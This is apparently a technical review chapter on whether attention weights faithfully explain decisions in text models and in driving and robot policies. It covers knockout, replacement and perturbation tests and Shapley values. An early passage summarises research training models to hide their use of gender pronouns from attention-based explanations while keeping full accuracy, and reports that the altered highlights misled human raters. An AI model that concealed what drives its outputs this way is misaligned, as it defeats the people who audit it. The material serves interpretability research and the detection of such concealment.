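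Training can also push attention towards the words that people have marked as justifying each answer. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, did this for sentences in which one person expresses an opinion about another. Performance improved by 4 to 8 points, and the weights more accurately indicated which words the model relied on.

To measure this, they ranked words by attention and counted how many a reader must check from the top to reach the word whose removal lowers the model's confidence most. They also added up the weights of the words above it. In the braking example, the vehicles matter most but have the smallest weight, so a reader would check all three groups, and the weights above them add up to 0.90. These two numbers avoid the noise from unimportant inputs that affects Kendall's τ.

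Training can also hide what a model uses. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added the penalty

−λ log(1 − m)

to the training objective, where m is the total attention on those words. One task was to tell whether a biography is about a man or a woman, using texts that they had labelled by their pronouns. A BiLSTM without access to the pronouns got 63.3% right. With them, it got 100% right and gave them 96.8% of its attention. After training with the penalty, it still got 100% right, but the pronouns' share was practically zero.

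Mixing information between words again makes it easy for a model to hide which words it uses. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, the BiLSTM still got over 99% right, because the pronouns' information had already spread to other words. A model that kept the words separate could also hide its use of the pronouns. It reduced their share of attention from 99.2% to 0.8% and still got 99.2% right by giving them longer vectors, though its accuracy fell to about 50% when the researchers set the pronouns' attention weights to zero. On a sentiment task, hiding failed for the two smaller models, which lost much of their accuracy, but the transformer BERT lost almost none.

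The researchers also tested whether the altered weights fool people. Three graduate students saw biographies with words highlighted by attention, along with a model's guess at whether the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. The researchers had selected the data so that gender was a useful clue. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalised model's, though the two models were about equally accurate. They still rated the penalised model's highlights 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, compared with 3.00 for the original's. The sample was small, but the students agreed almost perfectly with one another.

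A team might deliberately add such a penalty to a driving policy to stop it from using some input, and then take the low attention weight as proof that the policy ignores that input.

### Getting the direction right

The earlier figures on weights that point in the wrong direction come from the "faithfulness violation test" of Liu and colleagues. The test also works for scores that can be negative. An input should have a negative score if removing it makes the model more confident in its original answer. An explanation fails the test if the score with the largest absolute value has the wrong sign.

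The test's outcome can depend on how the tester removes the input. In the braking example, the road, which has the largest weight, passes the test if the tester sets its content to zero but fails if the tester deletes its token and rescales the other weights. Liu and colleagues averaged over three methods: deleting the input, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a neutral token.

The table gives average failure rates. The simpler models have one attention layer on top of a recurrent encoder, a convolutional encoder, or image features. The transformers answer questions about images.

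| Score | Simpler models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 42.5% | 46.8% |
| Raw attention | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| Weight × length of content | 24.4% | 42.3% |
| Weight × gradient | 6.9% | 28.7% |

In the transformers, raw attention was barely better than random scores at identifying the direction of an input's effect. The weights did correlate with the size of the effects, with an average rank correlation of 0.36, compared with 0 for random scores. A version of weight × gradient that combines all layers did better, failing in 21.2% of cases. Established tests such as sufficiency gave similar scores to explanations whether their direction was right or wrong, so they can't replace a test of direction.

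### Reruns on current language models

Few researchers have repeated the 2019 experiments exactly, but several recent papers address similar questions about current models. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, takes much the same position on the original dispute as Wiegreffe and Pinter, that attention is one plausible explanation but the output doesn't uniquely determine it.

The most constructive result comes from Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*. They wanted to predict how much a model's answer depends on each part of the text it has read. Averaging the attention weights over all heads worked poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model. They then gave each head h its own coefficient θ_h and scored each part s of the text by

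score(s) = Σ_h θ_h a_h(s)

where a_h(s) is the attention that head h gives to s. To fit the coefficients, they took 2,000 example texts, removed random parts of each one 32 times, and recorded how the probability of the answer changed. On new texts, the fitted scores predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that need many removals for every text. They also beat gradients on all three models that the researchers tested, including a distilled reasoning model.

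The attention weights of current transformers contain information about which inputs the models rely on, but simply averaging the weights can hide it. This method gets its coefficients from interventions, so it doesn't justify interpreting uncalibrated weights as explanations.

*ICE* (2026) also intervened on the input to compare attention with gradients, using seven language models and six languages. The gradient scored higher than attention for LFM2 in French (73.4% vs. 59.6%), but attention scored higher for Qwen in German (82.7% vs. 80.4%), so a result for one model is weak evidence about another.

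*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined why models sometimes use a word they have been told not to use. Attention to the forbidden word in the instruction averaged 0.011 when the model used the word and 0.012 when it avoided it, so these weights could not explain the difference. However, the results of Cohen-Wang and colleagues give reason to distrust averages over heads, which these figures are.

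In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation before the softmax, which increased the attention on these tokens by 16% to 24%. Two models showed no effect, one possibly got worse, and the effects on a fourth roughly cancelled out. They conclude that average attention describes a model's processing but does not cause its behaviour. The evidence for this is limited, because the mean weight in one model rose only from 0.0112 to 0.0139, and they confirmed the increase only for tokens five positions away, not for the longer distances at which they report no effect. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection also applies, since the models never learned to work with the altered weights.

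The 2019 warning about raw attention weights still holds for current models. But the results of Cohen-Wang and colleagues don't fit the stronger claim that attention has little to do with what a model relies on.

### What carries over to policies

Attention weights explained predictions best in text models that kept words separate until the attention layer. A policy with one token per feature group and no memory resembles these models, so its attention weights may explain its actions better than a BiLSTM's explain its predictions. The comparison is weaker for a policy with recurrent memory or several attention layers.

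Having few groups also allows more thorough tests. Serrano and Smith couldn't try every set of sentences to find the smallest one that changes a decision, but there are only seven sets to try with three groups and 127 with seven. Replacement weights are also rarer with fewer groups, for the reason Brunner and colleagues gave. With three groups, a policy that outputs only a brake score still has the range of replacement weights found earlier, but one that also outputs a steering angle usually has none.

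However, a ranking of three groups contains little information. Random weights would match the correct order one time in six, so an analyst needs to test many different situations before a correlation is meaningful. Attention is also much less useful as a shortcut here, because removing each of the three groups in turn takes only three more runs of a small network.

Steering and acceleration are continuous, so a test can't check whether the predicted class flips. Serrano and Smith warn that flips are too coarse a measure even for tasks with many possible outputs. A tester has to decide how large a change in the action must be to count, for example by measuring ordinary noise, as Lusvarghi and Gozalvez did. Liu and colleagues' test needs a similar choice. It could use the probability density that the policy gives to its original action in place of the model's confidence.

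Zhong and colleagues' remedy is mostly unavailable in reinforcement learning, which doesn't come with human labels for the inputs that justify each action. Tutek and Šnajder's penalty needs no labels and would be easy to try on a policy with recurrent memory.

Small changes in output matter more when a policy makes many decisions. Jain and Wallace treated a change of up to 0.01 in the output as no change. If replacement weights alter the braking probability by 0.01 at each of the 80 decisions in an eight-second drive, the two versions of the policy will sometimes choose differently. Even if they share their random draws, so that they differ as rarely as possible, the chance that they choose differently at least once is 1 − 0.99^80, or about 55%.

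Once the two policies act differently, their cars are in different positions and receive different inputs, which never happens to a classifier working through a fixed set of reviews. An adversary that matches the original policy on recorded drives may therefore behave differently when it drives by itself. To repeat the adversary test properly, a researcher would have to compare both policies' actions and returns in the situations each policy creates.

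## Testing the weights by intervening on the policy

A researcher who suspects that a policy relies on nearby vehicles can change something about the vehicles and check whether the policy acts differently. The table lists four common tests of this kind, from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What the researcher does | What a pass shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting small weights | Sets every weight below a cutoff to zero and lets the policy run | The policy performs as well without the inputs that had little weight | It leaves the order of the large weights untested |
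| Blocking a group | Sets all the weights on one group to zero | The policy needs to read that group directly | The group's information may still arrive through other tokens |
| Replacing a group's input | Feeds in other values for one group and keeps the rest | The action depends on the group | The result depends on the choice of values |
| Inserting or removing an object | Changes one object in an otherwise normal scene | The action depends on that object | The scene may be unusual, and the effect need not involve attention |

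### Cutting small weights

Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, trained reinforcement learning agents to play Atari games through an attention bottleneck. An image network turns the screen into a 27 × 20 grid, with a key and a value vector at each location. A recurrent network, which chooses the actions, sends four queries to the grid and gets back a weighted sum of the values for each query. The only other information it receives about the game is the previous action and reward. The bottleneck did not hurt performance overall. Over 57 games, the agents' median score was 407% of human level, compared with 285% for an ordinary network without attention.

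After training, Mott and colleagues set every attention weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero, rescaled the rest, and let the agents play 15 times with this change and 15 times without it.

| Game | Score with the cut, relative to the score without it |
|---|---|
| Breakout | 88% ± 11 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 89% ± 13 |
| Seaquest | 116% ± 29 |
| Space Invaders | 98% ± 12 |

They conclude that the agents mostly use information from high-attention regions, and that this justifies inspecting the attention maps by eye to see what information an agent uses. The scores support the first conclusion, though not very precisely. The average across the four games, weighted by precision, is about 93% ± 7, which is compatible with no loss or with a loss of about a fifth.

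The second conclusion claims more than the test shows. The test keeps both a location with a weight of 0.30 and one with a weight of 0.04, and the agent might rely more on the second. The image network also has a recurrent layer, which mixes neighbouring locations and earlier frames before the attention layer applies its weights. Information from a dark part of the map can therefore reach the action through a bright part, even when the dark part's weight is cut. Blanking out the pixels in the dark parts would be a stricter test, but it would give the agent unfamiliar screens.

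Mott and colleagues also compared the maps with a saliency method. They blurred a frame at one small point at a time and recorded how much the agent's action probabilities and value estimate changed. In Ms. Pac-Man, the action probabilities were most sensitive to the area around the player, which matched one attention head. The value estimate was most sensitive to paths that the player might take later, which matched another head. The comparison was made by looking at example frames, so we don't know how close the match is in general. It does suggest that the second head contributes mainly to the estimate of future reward, which is a reason to be cautious about interpreting its map as the agent planning its next move.

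When the inputs have names, the cutoff can remove too little or, with many tokens, too much. If three groups have weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the cutoff is 0.07, so the test removes nothing and the policy passes automatically. In the "complete" driving policy of Benabdelouahad and colleagues, 40 tokens for other road users share 5.6% of the weight, or 0.14% each. If any token in the scene had a weight above 1.4%, the cut could delete most of the group. An analyst should therefore report how much of each group's attention share the cut removed.

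### Blocking one group

Researchers usually block a group by adding a huge negative number to its attention scores before the softmax, which makes its weights zero. This is called attention knockout. Most recent knockout studies of policies concern robots that learned mainly by imitating demonstrations, so their results may not apply to policies trained by reward, although researchers can use the same methods on them.

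In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested two such policies, π0.5 and OpenVLA, which take camera images and a written instruction. The table shows how often the policies completed simulated tasks when the tokens that produce the action could not attend to certain inputs. Each figure averages results over four sets of tasks, with 200 episodes per set.

| Blocked input | π0.5 | OpenVLA |
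|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9% | 70.5% |
| Images | 1.0% | 23.4% |
| All text | 83.1% | 0.0% |

The two policies use their inputs in different ways, but "all text" includes formatting tokens as well as the instruction. On the longest tasks, blocking all text lowered π0.5's success from 93.5% to 39.0%. Blocking only the words of the instruction lowered it to 86.0%, while blocking only the start marker and the line break lowered it to 57.5%. Much of the loss therefore came from these two formatting tokens. A driving policy with an empty token that absorbs spare attention weight could cause the same confusion if an analyst counted that token as part of a named group.

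The result also depends on how a token is removed. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) compares two ways of removing the first token in a robot policy: blocking its attention score, which shifts weight to other tokens, and setting its value vector to zero, which doesn't. From all 15 starting states, blocking the score changed the final action less than zeroing the value vector did, even though on average it changed the attention layer's output more. The size of a change inside the network is therefore a poor guide to its effect on the action.

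### Information that arrives by another route

Blocking only the words of the instruction during action generation lowered π0.5's average success by just 1.3 points. The policy may still be using the instruction through its image tokens. The image and instruction tokens attend to each other before the action tokens attend to either, so the image tokens may already contain the instruction. We can call this a relay, meaning that blocked information reaches the action through other tokens that already contain it.

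Shi and colleagues' other results suggest that π0.5 does use a relay. When they blocked the exchange between image and instruction tokens but let the action tokens read both, average success fell to 40.0%. On the tasks designed to test whether the robot pursues the right goal, success fell from 96.0% to 11.5%.

Not all of that loss comes from missing information. On the longest tasks, blocking the exchange reduced success to zero, but blocking the action tokens from attending to the text as well raised it to 71.5%. Without access to the images, the text tokens probably contained something the later layers had never processed in training, so attending to them did more harm than ignoring them. Blocking the text as well didn't help on the other three sets of tasks, so this kind of disruption is hard to predict.

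Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, allow a cleaner measurement. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tests a model that has to report a letter shown in an image. The model's final token can get the letter directly from the image or through the tokens in between. When the researchers blocked the in-between tokens from the image, 96.4% of the answers survived. When they also blocked the 32 attention heads through which the final token reads the image directly, only 2.6% survived. Blocking only the in-between tokens would therefore have made them seem useless.

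*What's in the Image?* (2024) and *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also describe models that obtain visual information through text tokens when they can't attend to the image directly. Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, point out that knocking out the direct route measures only that route. When they stopped the answer from attending to a question placed just before it, accuracy fell by only 5.6 percentage points. Blocking random stretches of text of the same length changed accuracy by less than one point. Without this control, which is easy to copy, a small drop is hard to interpret.

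Researchers can deal with relays in three ways. The first is to block the group from every token that might pass its information on, not just from the tokens that produce the action. The second is to block several neighbouring layers at once, because skip connections can carry information past a single blocked layer. Shi and colleagues used windows of three, five and seven layers for this reason. The third is to replace the group's raw input, which changes what travels along every route.

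A policy with separate tokens, one attention layer and no memory cannot relay information between groups. A recurrent memory can relay a group's information from earlier time steps, so the researcher has to block the group from the start of the episode, or at least for longer than the memory lasts.

### Comparing attention profiles with knockouts

*EWAM* (2026) compares attention shares with knockout effects in a robot policy of the same name. The policy has 30 layers and predicts a short video of the future along with its actions. In every layer, the action tokens can attend to each other, to video tokens, and to vision-language tokens, which contain the instruction and the current image. The full policy succeeded in 92.8% of 5,000 episodes. The table shows how much of the action tokens' attention went to each source and how many percentage points the success rate fell when the researchers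 blocked it.

| Source and layers | Attention share | Loss of success |
|---|---|---|
| Video, layers 0–9 | 14.1% | 0.8 points |
| Video, layers 10–19 | 24.3% | 92.6 points |
| Video, layers 20–29 | 15.3% | 27.0 points |
| Vision-language, layers 0–9 | 75.4% | 16.3 points |

The attention profile matches the blocking results in one respect, since video has its largest share in the middle layers, where blocking it does the most damage. But video's share is almost the same in the first and last groups of layers, while blocking it causes losses of 0.8 and 27.0 points, respectively. The largest share in the table, 75.4%, goes to another source, and blocking that source causes a much smaller loss than blocking video in the middle layers.

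This may be partly because action tokens that can't read the video in the first ten layers can still read it in the next ten. An attention share doesn't show whether the policy can read the same information in a later layer.

EWAM's design makes the shares easier to interpret than they would be in most large policies, because video tokens and vision-language tokens can't attend to each other. In a version trained without this restriction, the vision-language tokens in the last ten layers placed 82% of their attention on the video, so weight on a vision-language token could easily reflect indirect use of the video.

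A separate experiment trained policies from the start without access to video in the middle layers. They reached 78%, compared with 83% for the full design trained the same way. These policies had no robot pretraining, so the numbers aren't directly comparable with the table, but a loss of 5 points is still much smaller than a loss of 92.6. A knockout measures how much a particular trained policy relies on an input, not whether another policy could learn the task without it.

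### Replacing a group's input

The loss of 92.6 points might mean only that EWAM's later layers need some video content to be present. To check this, the researchers replaced the content without blocking the later layers' access to it. They recorded the policy's internal predictions of the future during one successful run and inserted them into the first three decisions of other runs of the same task. Across five tasks, the number of successful runs fell from 25 out of 25 to 4.

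In one task, the robot has to adjust a bottle with its right or left arm, depending on which way the bottle faces. In the recorded run, it used the right arm. In all five runs with the inserted predictions, it began with the right arm, although three of the bottles required the left. The content of the predictions therefore steered the action. For the other four tasks, the only evidence is that most of the altered runs failed, which general disruption could also cause.

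An even better test would be to predict the new action before making the change. *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) does this for robots that reach for one of two objects. If an internal representation specifies which object to reach for, replacing it with one from a different instruction should send the arm to the other object. If it specifies only where the objects are, replacing it with one from a different image should change where the arm reaches. An analyst could test a driving policy in the same way by inserting the representation of a stopped truck from another scene. Braking at the right distance for that truck would be much better evidence than erratic driving.

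The result can depend on the choice of replacement. When Shi and colleagues painted over the robot's gripper in the background colour, π0.5's average success fell by 52.9 points. Painting it black lowered success by only 6.7 points, presumably because a black shape still shows where the gripper is. For OpenVLA, hiding the whole robot lowered success by between 66 and 69 points with each of three replacements, so it is much safer to conclude that OpenVLA depends on seeing the robot.

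Text inputs have the same problem. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) altered the instructions given to two robot policies in five ways. Naming an object that wasn't in the scene changed the predicted actions comparatively little, but reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", changed them a lot. Someone who tested the policies only by naming absent objects would have underestimated how much they use the instruction.

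Replacement can also reveal cases where attention does not match behaviour. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave robots a new instruction without changing the scene. The new instruction changed the policies' internal action predictions, but attention from the word for the new target could stay on the original object.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, found that what a policy relies on can change with little change in its attention maps. They used the image's average colour to cover the object that π0.5 was supposed to handle, and the internal state near the action output changed by 5.6% of its length. They then altered how the last third of the layers combine their updates, without retraining the policy or editing its attention weights. Covering the object now changed the state by 8.7%. Covering background areas of the same size had a smaller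 effect in both versions, so the altered policy wasn't just more sensitive to everything.

The attention maps of the two versions looked nearly the same, and so did the share of attention on the object. Their behaviour differed mostly on tasks with changed target objects or goals, where success rose from 6.8% to 18.8%. Success fell slightly on three of the other four sets of tasks, and the average rose from 48.2% to 50.1%. Nobody could have told from the attention weights alone which version depended more on the object.

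### Inserting an object

Replacing a whole group can produce impossible inputs, such as a route that leaves the road, whereas adding or removing one object usually keeps the scene plausible. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez removed one road user at a time, and Mott and colleagues added an object in Seaquest, a game in which a submarine shoots at fish.

At the start of an episode, they pasted a fish coming from the left into the image, which never happens at that point in training. The fish existed only in the agent's input pixels, not in the game, so it could not be hit. The agent attended to it, moved towards it, fired and turned away. When the fish didn't disappear, the agent turned back and fired again.

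This is good evidence that the agent responds to fish and hasn't just memorised when they appear, but weaker evidence about the role of attention. The fish changed both the attention map and the action, but an agent without an attention layer might also have fired at it. To test the role of attention, one could paste in the fish and block the attention weights at its location. If the agent still fired, information about the fish must have reached the policy some other way. Pasting in a harmless shape of the same size would also help test whether the agent fires at any unexpected object. Mott and colleagues show one sequence and don't report how often the agent reacted this way.

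### From one action to a whole episode

Wulff and Cangelosi measured changes in single predictions, using recorded robot data, while Shi and colleagues measured success over whole episodes. The two kinds of measurement can give different results. In two of EWAM's bottle runs, the inserted predictions changed many of the robot's actions and made its first grasp miss. Once the researchers stopped inserting them, the robot located the bottle again and still completed the task.

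Reinforcement learning has an exact formula that connects the two. The advantage A(s, a) is the average surprise δ from taking action a in situation s, assuming that the value function is accurate. If an intervention changes how the policy acts, its expected return changes by

E[Σ_t γ^t A(s_t, a_t)]

where the average runs over episodes with the intervention in place. If there are only two actions, each step contributes the change in the probability of an action times the difference in return between the two actions.

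Suppose that replacing the route raises the probability of braking from 0.1 to 0.5 at each of 20 steps on an empty road, where braking needlessly loses 0.001 points. Ignoring the discount, the total loss is 20 × 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.008 points. Now suppose that replacing the vehicles lowers the probability of braking from 0.92 to 0.82 at a single step, where failing to brake causes a collision with a penalty of 1 point. The loss is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 points. Replacing the vehicles changes the probability of braking by only a quarter as much, and at only one step, but the loss is more than twelve times as large.

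Averages over ordinary driving can miss a group that matters only in rare states. Suppose another car cuts in on one drive in 100, and the policy relies on nearby vehicles for ten of the 80 decisions in that drive. If reliance is 0.82 at those ten decisions and zero at all others, the average over all decisions is about 0.001. A sample of 50 drives has a 61% chance of containing no cut-ins, and a sample of about 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

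Whole-episode tests have a different weakness. If a researcher hides the vehicles for an entire drive, the first odd action may put the car somewhere it has never been, and every later action is then taken in unfamiliar conditions. A low return could reflect this growing unfamiliarity more than how the policy normally uses information about the vehicles. Researchers can limit the problem by replacing the input for one second, then restoring it and letting the episode continue. They can compare the result with an episode in which the policy takes random actions for the same second, which shows how much a brief disturbance lowers the return regardless of its cause.

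### A protocol for one policy

The following procedure combines these tests for a driving policy with five feature groups. The sample sizes are suggestions.

1. List the feature groups and trace every route from each group to the action, including memory and skip connections. Treat empty tokens as a separate group.
2. Choose at least two replacements for each group before running any tests. For nearby vehicles, one could be the vehicles from another moment on a similar road, and the other could be the current vehicles moved ten metres further away.
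3. Sample about 1,000 moments from at least 300 of the policy's own drives. Collect another 1,000 in which a collision is close or something else unusual is happening, and report the two sets separately.
4. At each moment, replace one group at a time and record how much the action changes. For probabilities, use half the sum of the absolute differences, which for a choice between braking and not braking is simply the change in the braking probability. For steering, use the change in angle. Disregard changes smaller than the policy's ordinary noise.
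5. Restore the input, block the attention weights on the same group, and record the change again. As a control, block the same number of randomly chosen tokens.
6. Run whole episodes with the group's input replaced throughout, replaced for one second, and unchanged. Use the same starting scenes and random draws each time. Record collisions and progress as well as the return.
7. Repeat everything with policies from at least five training seeds and report each one separately.
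8. Compare the changes in action from step 4 with the attention shares at the same moments.

For step 6, a random policy's score is a useful lower limit. When Itaya and colleagues inverted their agent's attention mask, the score fell to the random level in Breakout but stayed above it in Seaquest, so the agent was still doing something useful in Seaquest.

Replacing the input and blocking the weights are more informative together than separately:

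| Effect of replacing the input | Effect of blocking the weights | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The action depends on the group, and the information passes through these weights |
| Large | Small | The information also reaches the action by another route |
| Small | Large | The later layers need some content there, but the details matter little |
| Small | Small | The policy doesn't rely on the group at these moments, or another group carries the same information |

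To distinguish between the two explanations in the last row, the researcher can replace both overlapping groups, such as the radar and the camera, at once.

Several seeds are necessary because a single policy may be atypical. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 20 trained agents for each version of a modified Pong game to check whether differences in attention accompany differences in play. Five seeds would at least show whether the agreement between weights and reliance is stable across training runs.

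Step 8 is to rank the groups at each moment by attention share and by change in action, and to compare the two rankings with Kendall's τ. In the earlier braking example, the road ranked first by attention, the route second and the vehicles last. The braking probability changed most when the vehicles' content was set to zero and least when the road's was, so τ is −1. But the effects of the road and the route were both about 0.02, so their order could easily be noise. It is better to treat such groups as tied, and to leave out moments at which no group has a clear effect. It is also worth reporting the share of moments at which the same group ranks first in both rankings. With five groups, random weights would produce this match 20% of the time.

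High agreement can still be misleading if the ranking hardly ever changes. If the road comes first in both rankings at nearly every moment, the weights would agree well with the changes in action even if they never responded to what was happening on the road. One way to check for this is to replace each moment's attention shares with the policy's average shares and calculate the agreement again. If the agreement is just as high, the weights may describe what the policy generally relies on, but they don't explain why it braked at one moment and not at another.

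## Comparing attention with other measures of feature importance

The protocol above measures a group's importance by replacing its input. Researchers also use gradients, perturbation maps and Shapley values, and they often treat attention weights as another measure of the same thing. Of the 32 papers that Saulières lists under saliency maps, 15 take the map from an attention mechanism and 7 compute it from gradients. Two accurate measures can rank the feature groups differently because they measure different things, so a disagreement between attention and another measure does not by itself show that attention is wrong.

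In the braking example, with the weights held fixed, raising a group's content by 1 raises the brake score by that group's attention weight, which is 0.70 for the road and 0.10 for the vehicles. The weights therefore correctly measure how much small changes in content affect the score, but not how much the current content contributes to it, since the vehicles account for nearly all of the score. A gradient method would rank the road higher and a removal test would rank the vehicles higher, and both rankings would be correct because the two methods measure different things.

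### Gradients

For a policy with output π(s), the gradient score of input j is

g_j(s) = |∂π(s)/∂s_j|

The gradient measures how fast the action changes in response to small changes in an input. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network produce scores for all the inputs, so gradients take little more computation than attention weights.

Gradients can miss an input that matters a lot. Suppose a truck has stopped five metres ahead, and the policy gives braking a score of 7, which a sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.999. The sigmoid's slope there is only about 0.001, so every input has a tiny gradient. Moving the truck by a few centimetres would barely change the probability, but removing the truck might lower it to 0.1.

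Gradients also depend on units. A gradient of 0.02 per metre is 20 per kilometre, so a change of units can make distance look a thousand times as important. Analysts need to put the inputs on a common scale before comparing gradients. They also have to decide how to combine the gradients within a group of inputs, since adding them up favours larger groups.

### Perturbation saliency

Perturbation methods make a larger change and observe the result. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred one small area of the screen at a time:

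I′ = (1 − M) × I + M × A

Here I is the current frame, A is a blurred copy of it, and M is a mask that is largest at the chosen point and fades out around it. They then computed one score for the policy and one for the value function:

S_policy = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

S_value = ½ (V(I) − V(I′))²

where u contains the action scores that the final softmax turns into probabilities. They chose a blur because a patch of constant colour adds information of its own. A grey square, for example, might make an image classifier more confident that the picture contains an elephant.

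The method runs the network once for every location. Greydanus and colleagues saved time by testing only every fifth pixel in each direction, which takes 256 runs for their 80 × 80 frames. With five named groups, a similar test takes five runs for each choice of replacement.

They compared action scores instead of probabilities because this gave sharper maps, but sharper maps aren't necessarily more faithful. If a blur adds 2 to the scores of all three available actions, the probabilities stay the same, yet S_policy is ½ (2² + 2² + 2²) = 6. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, describe the same ambiguity in agents that choose the action with the highest estimated return, like Leurent and Mercat's driving policy.

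One of the agents that Greydanus and colleagues studied beat the computer-controlled opponent at Pong more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball. They concluded that the agent exploits the game's predictability and has overfitted to this opponent. However, their method blurs only the current frame, and the agent has a recurrent memory, so information about the ball from earlier frames could still affect its action. The map therefore doesn't show that the agent ignores the ball. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019), which surveys how reinforcement learning papers use saliency maps, lists the overfitting conclusion among claims supported by a reason but not by an experiment.

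The evidence that the maps can reveal a shortcut is better. In a workshop version of the paper, Greydanus and colleagues encoded the action an expert agent would take in "hint pixels" at the top of each frame. They trained some agents to imitate the expert with these hints, and others with random pixels in the same place. The two kinds of agent appeared to play alike, but their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. This test used one strong cue in an otherwise unused part of the screen, so it doesn't show whether the maps can rank several inputs that all matter.

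### Shapley values

Removing one input at a time can be misleading when inputs overlap or depend on each other. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, deal with this by considering every combination of inputs. Let v(C) be the braking probability when the policy has only the groups in the set C. With n groups, the Shapley value of group g is

φ_g = Σ_C [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C with g) − v(C)]

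where the sum runs over all sets C that don't contain g. This is the average change from adding g, over all the orders in which an analyst could reveal the groups. With two groups, A and B, there are only two orders, so

φ_A = ½ [v(A) − v(none)] + ½ [v(A, B) − v(B)]

The table gives braking probabilities for two invented pairs of groups. Radar and camera carry the same information about a stopped car. Road geometry and the route are useful only together, because detecting that the car is about to enter a sharp bend requires both.

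| Groups available | Radar and camera | Road geometry and route |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| First only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Second only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Removing the radar changes nothing, while removing the road geometry lowers the probability by 0.8. Yet both have a Shapley value of 0.4 (½ × 0.8 + ½ × 0 for the radar, and ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.8 for the road). A removal test is therefore better for checking whether the policy needs an input, and Shapley values are better for dividing credit among inputs.

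Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that Shapley values are the only way to divide credit that satisfies four fairness rules. If v measures the policy's behavior when it has only some of the inputs, the credits must add up to v(all) − v(none). Two groups of inputs that always make the same difference must get equal credit, and a group that never makes a difference must get none. Finally, if v is a weighted sum of other measures, its credits must be the same weighted sum of theirs. But the rules don't specify how the policy should act when some inputs are missing, and different choices of v can give very different Shapley values.

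*Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2021) proves that attention weights can't be Shapley values except in a degenerate case. The same is true of scores from removing one input at a time, so a mismatch with Shapley values counts against removal tests as much as against attention. The paper also proves that attention flow, Abnar and Zuidema's tracing method, does give Shapley values within a layer. However, these values divide up the flow of attention, not the change in the policy's action.

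The number of combinations doubles with every additional input. Five groups have 32 combinations, but 280 separate tokens have about 10^84. *groupShapley* (2021) reduces the computation by treating each group as a single player. The result can differ from the sum of the values computed for each feature in the group. Suppose a vehicle's distance, its speed and the curve of the road raise the probability of braking by 0.6, but only when the policy has all three. Each feature gets 0.2, so the vehicle's two features add up to 0.4 and the road gets 0.2. If the vehicle counts as one player, it and the road get 0.3 each. Adding up feature values can therefore give a group a larger value because it has more features, much as adding up attention weights can give it a larger total because it has more tokens.

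*Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (Bezold, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) compares gradients with Shapley values, estimated with the widely used software package SHAP. The policy it studies controls a factory's air compressors using the tank pressure, demand forecasts and each compressor's current load. Both measures ranked pressure first in every configuration and mostly agreed on the other inputs. But with three compressors and three forecast values, SHAP ranked one compressor's load above the first forecast, and gradients ranked them the other way round. The policy has no attention layer, so this shows how much two standard measures can differ without attention.

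They also applied SHAP to a policy after only five rounds of training, and a compressor's load ranked as the most important input. They conclude that explanations are informative only once a policy performs reasonably well. But a faithful explanation of a bad policy should look strange, and it may be what a developer needs to find the fault.

### Importance for the action, the return and the value estimate

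Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish three quantities whose credit an analyst might want to divide. Each has its own definition of v(C):

- For the action, v(C) is the average probability of that action over all the situations the policy meets that match the known inputs.
- For the return, v(C) is the return the agent would get if it acted on that average in the current situation and used all its inputs everywhere else.
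- For the value estimate, v(C) is the average of the estimated return over the matching situations. The agent's behaviour stays the same.

In their example, a car follows road signs. The first sign points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the second points left and gives 2 miles. The car loses 1 point for each turn and earns 10 for reaching the destination. At the first junction, both turns lead to the destination by equally long routes. At the second, a wrong turn takes the car off the map.

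| Quantity | Neither reading known | Both known | Credit for each reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign: probability of turning right | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| First sign: return | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First sign: estimated return | 8.5 | 8 | −0.25 |
| Second sign: probability of turning left | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Second sign: return | 4 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Second sign: estimated return | 8.5 | 9 | 0.25 |

The first sign determines which way the car turns, but it doesn't affect the return, because both turns are equally good. The sign does lower the estimated return, because it shows that the destination is still far away.

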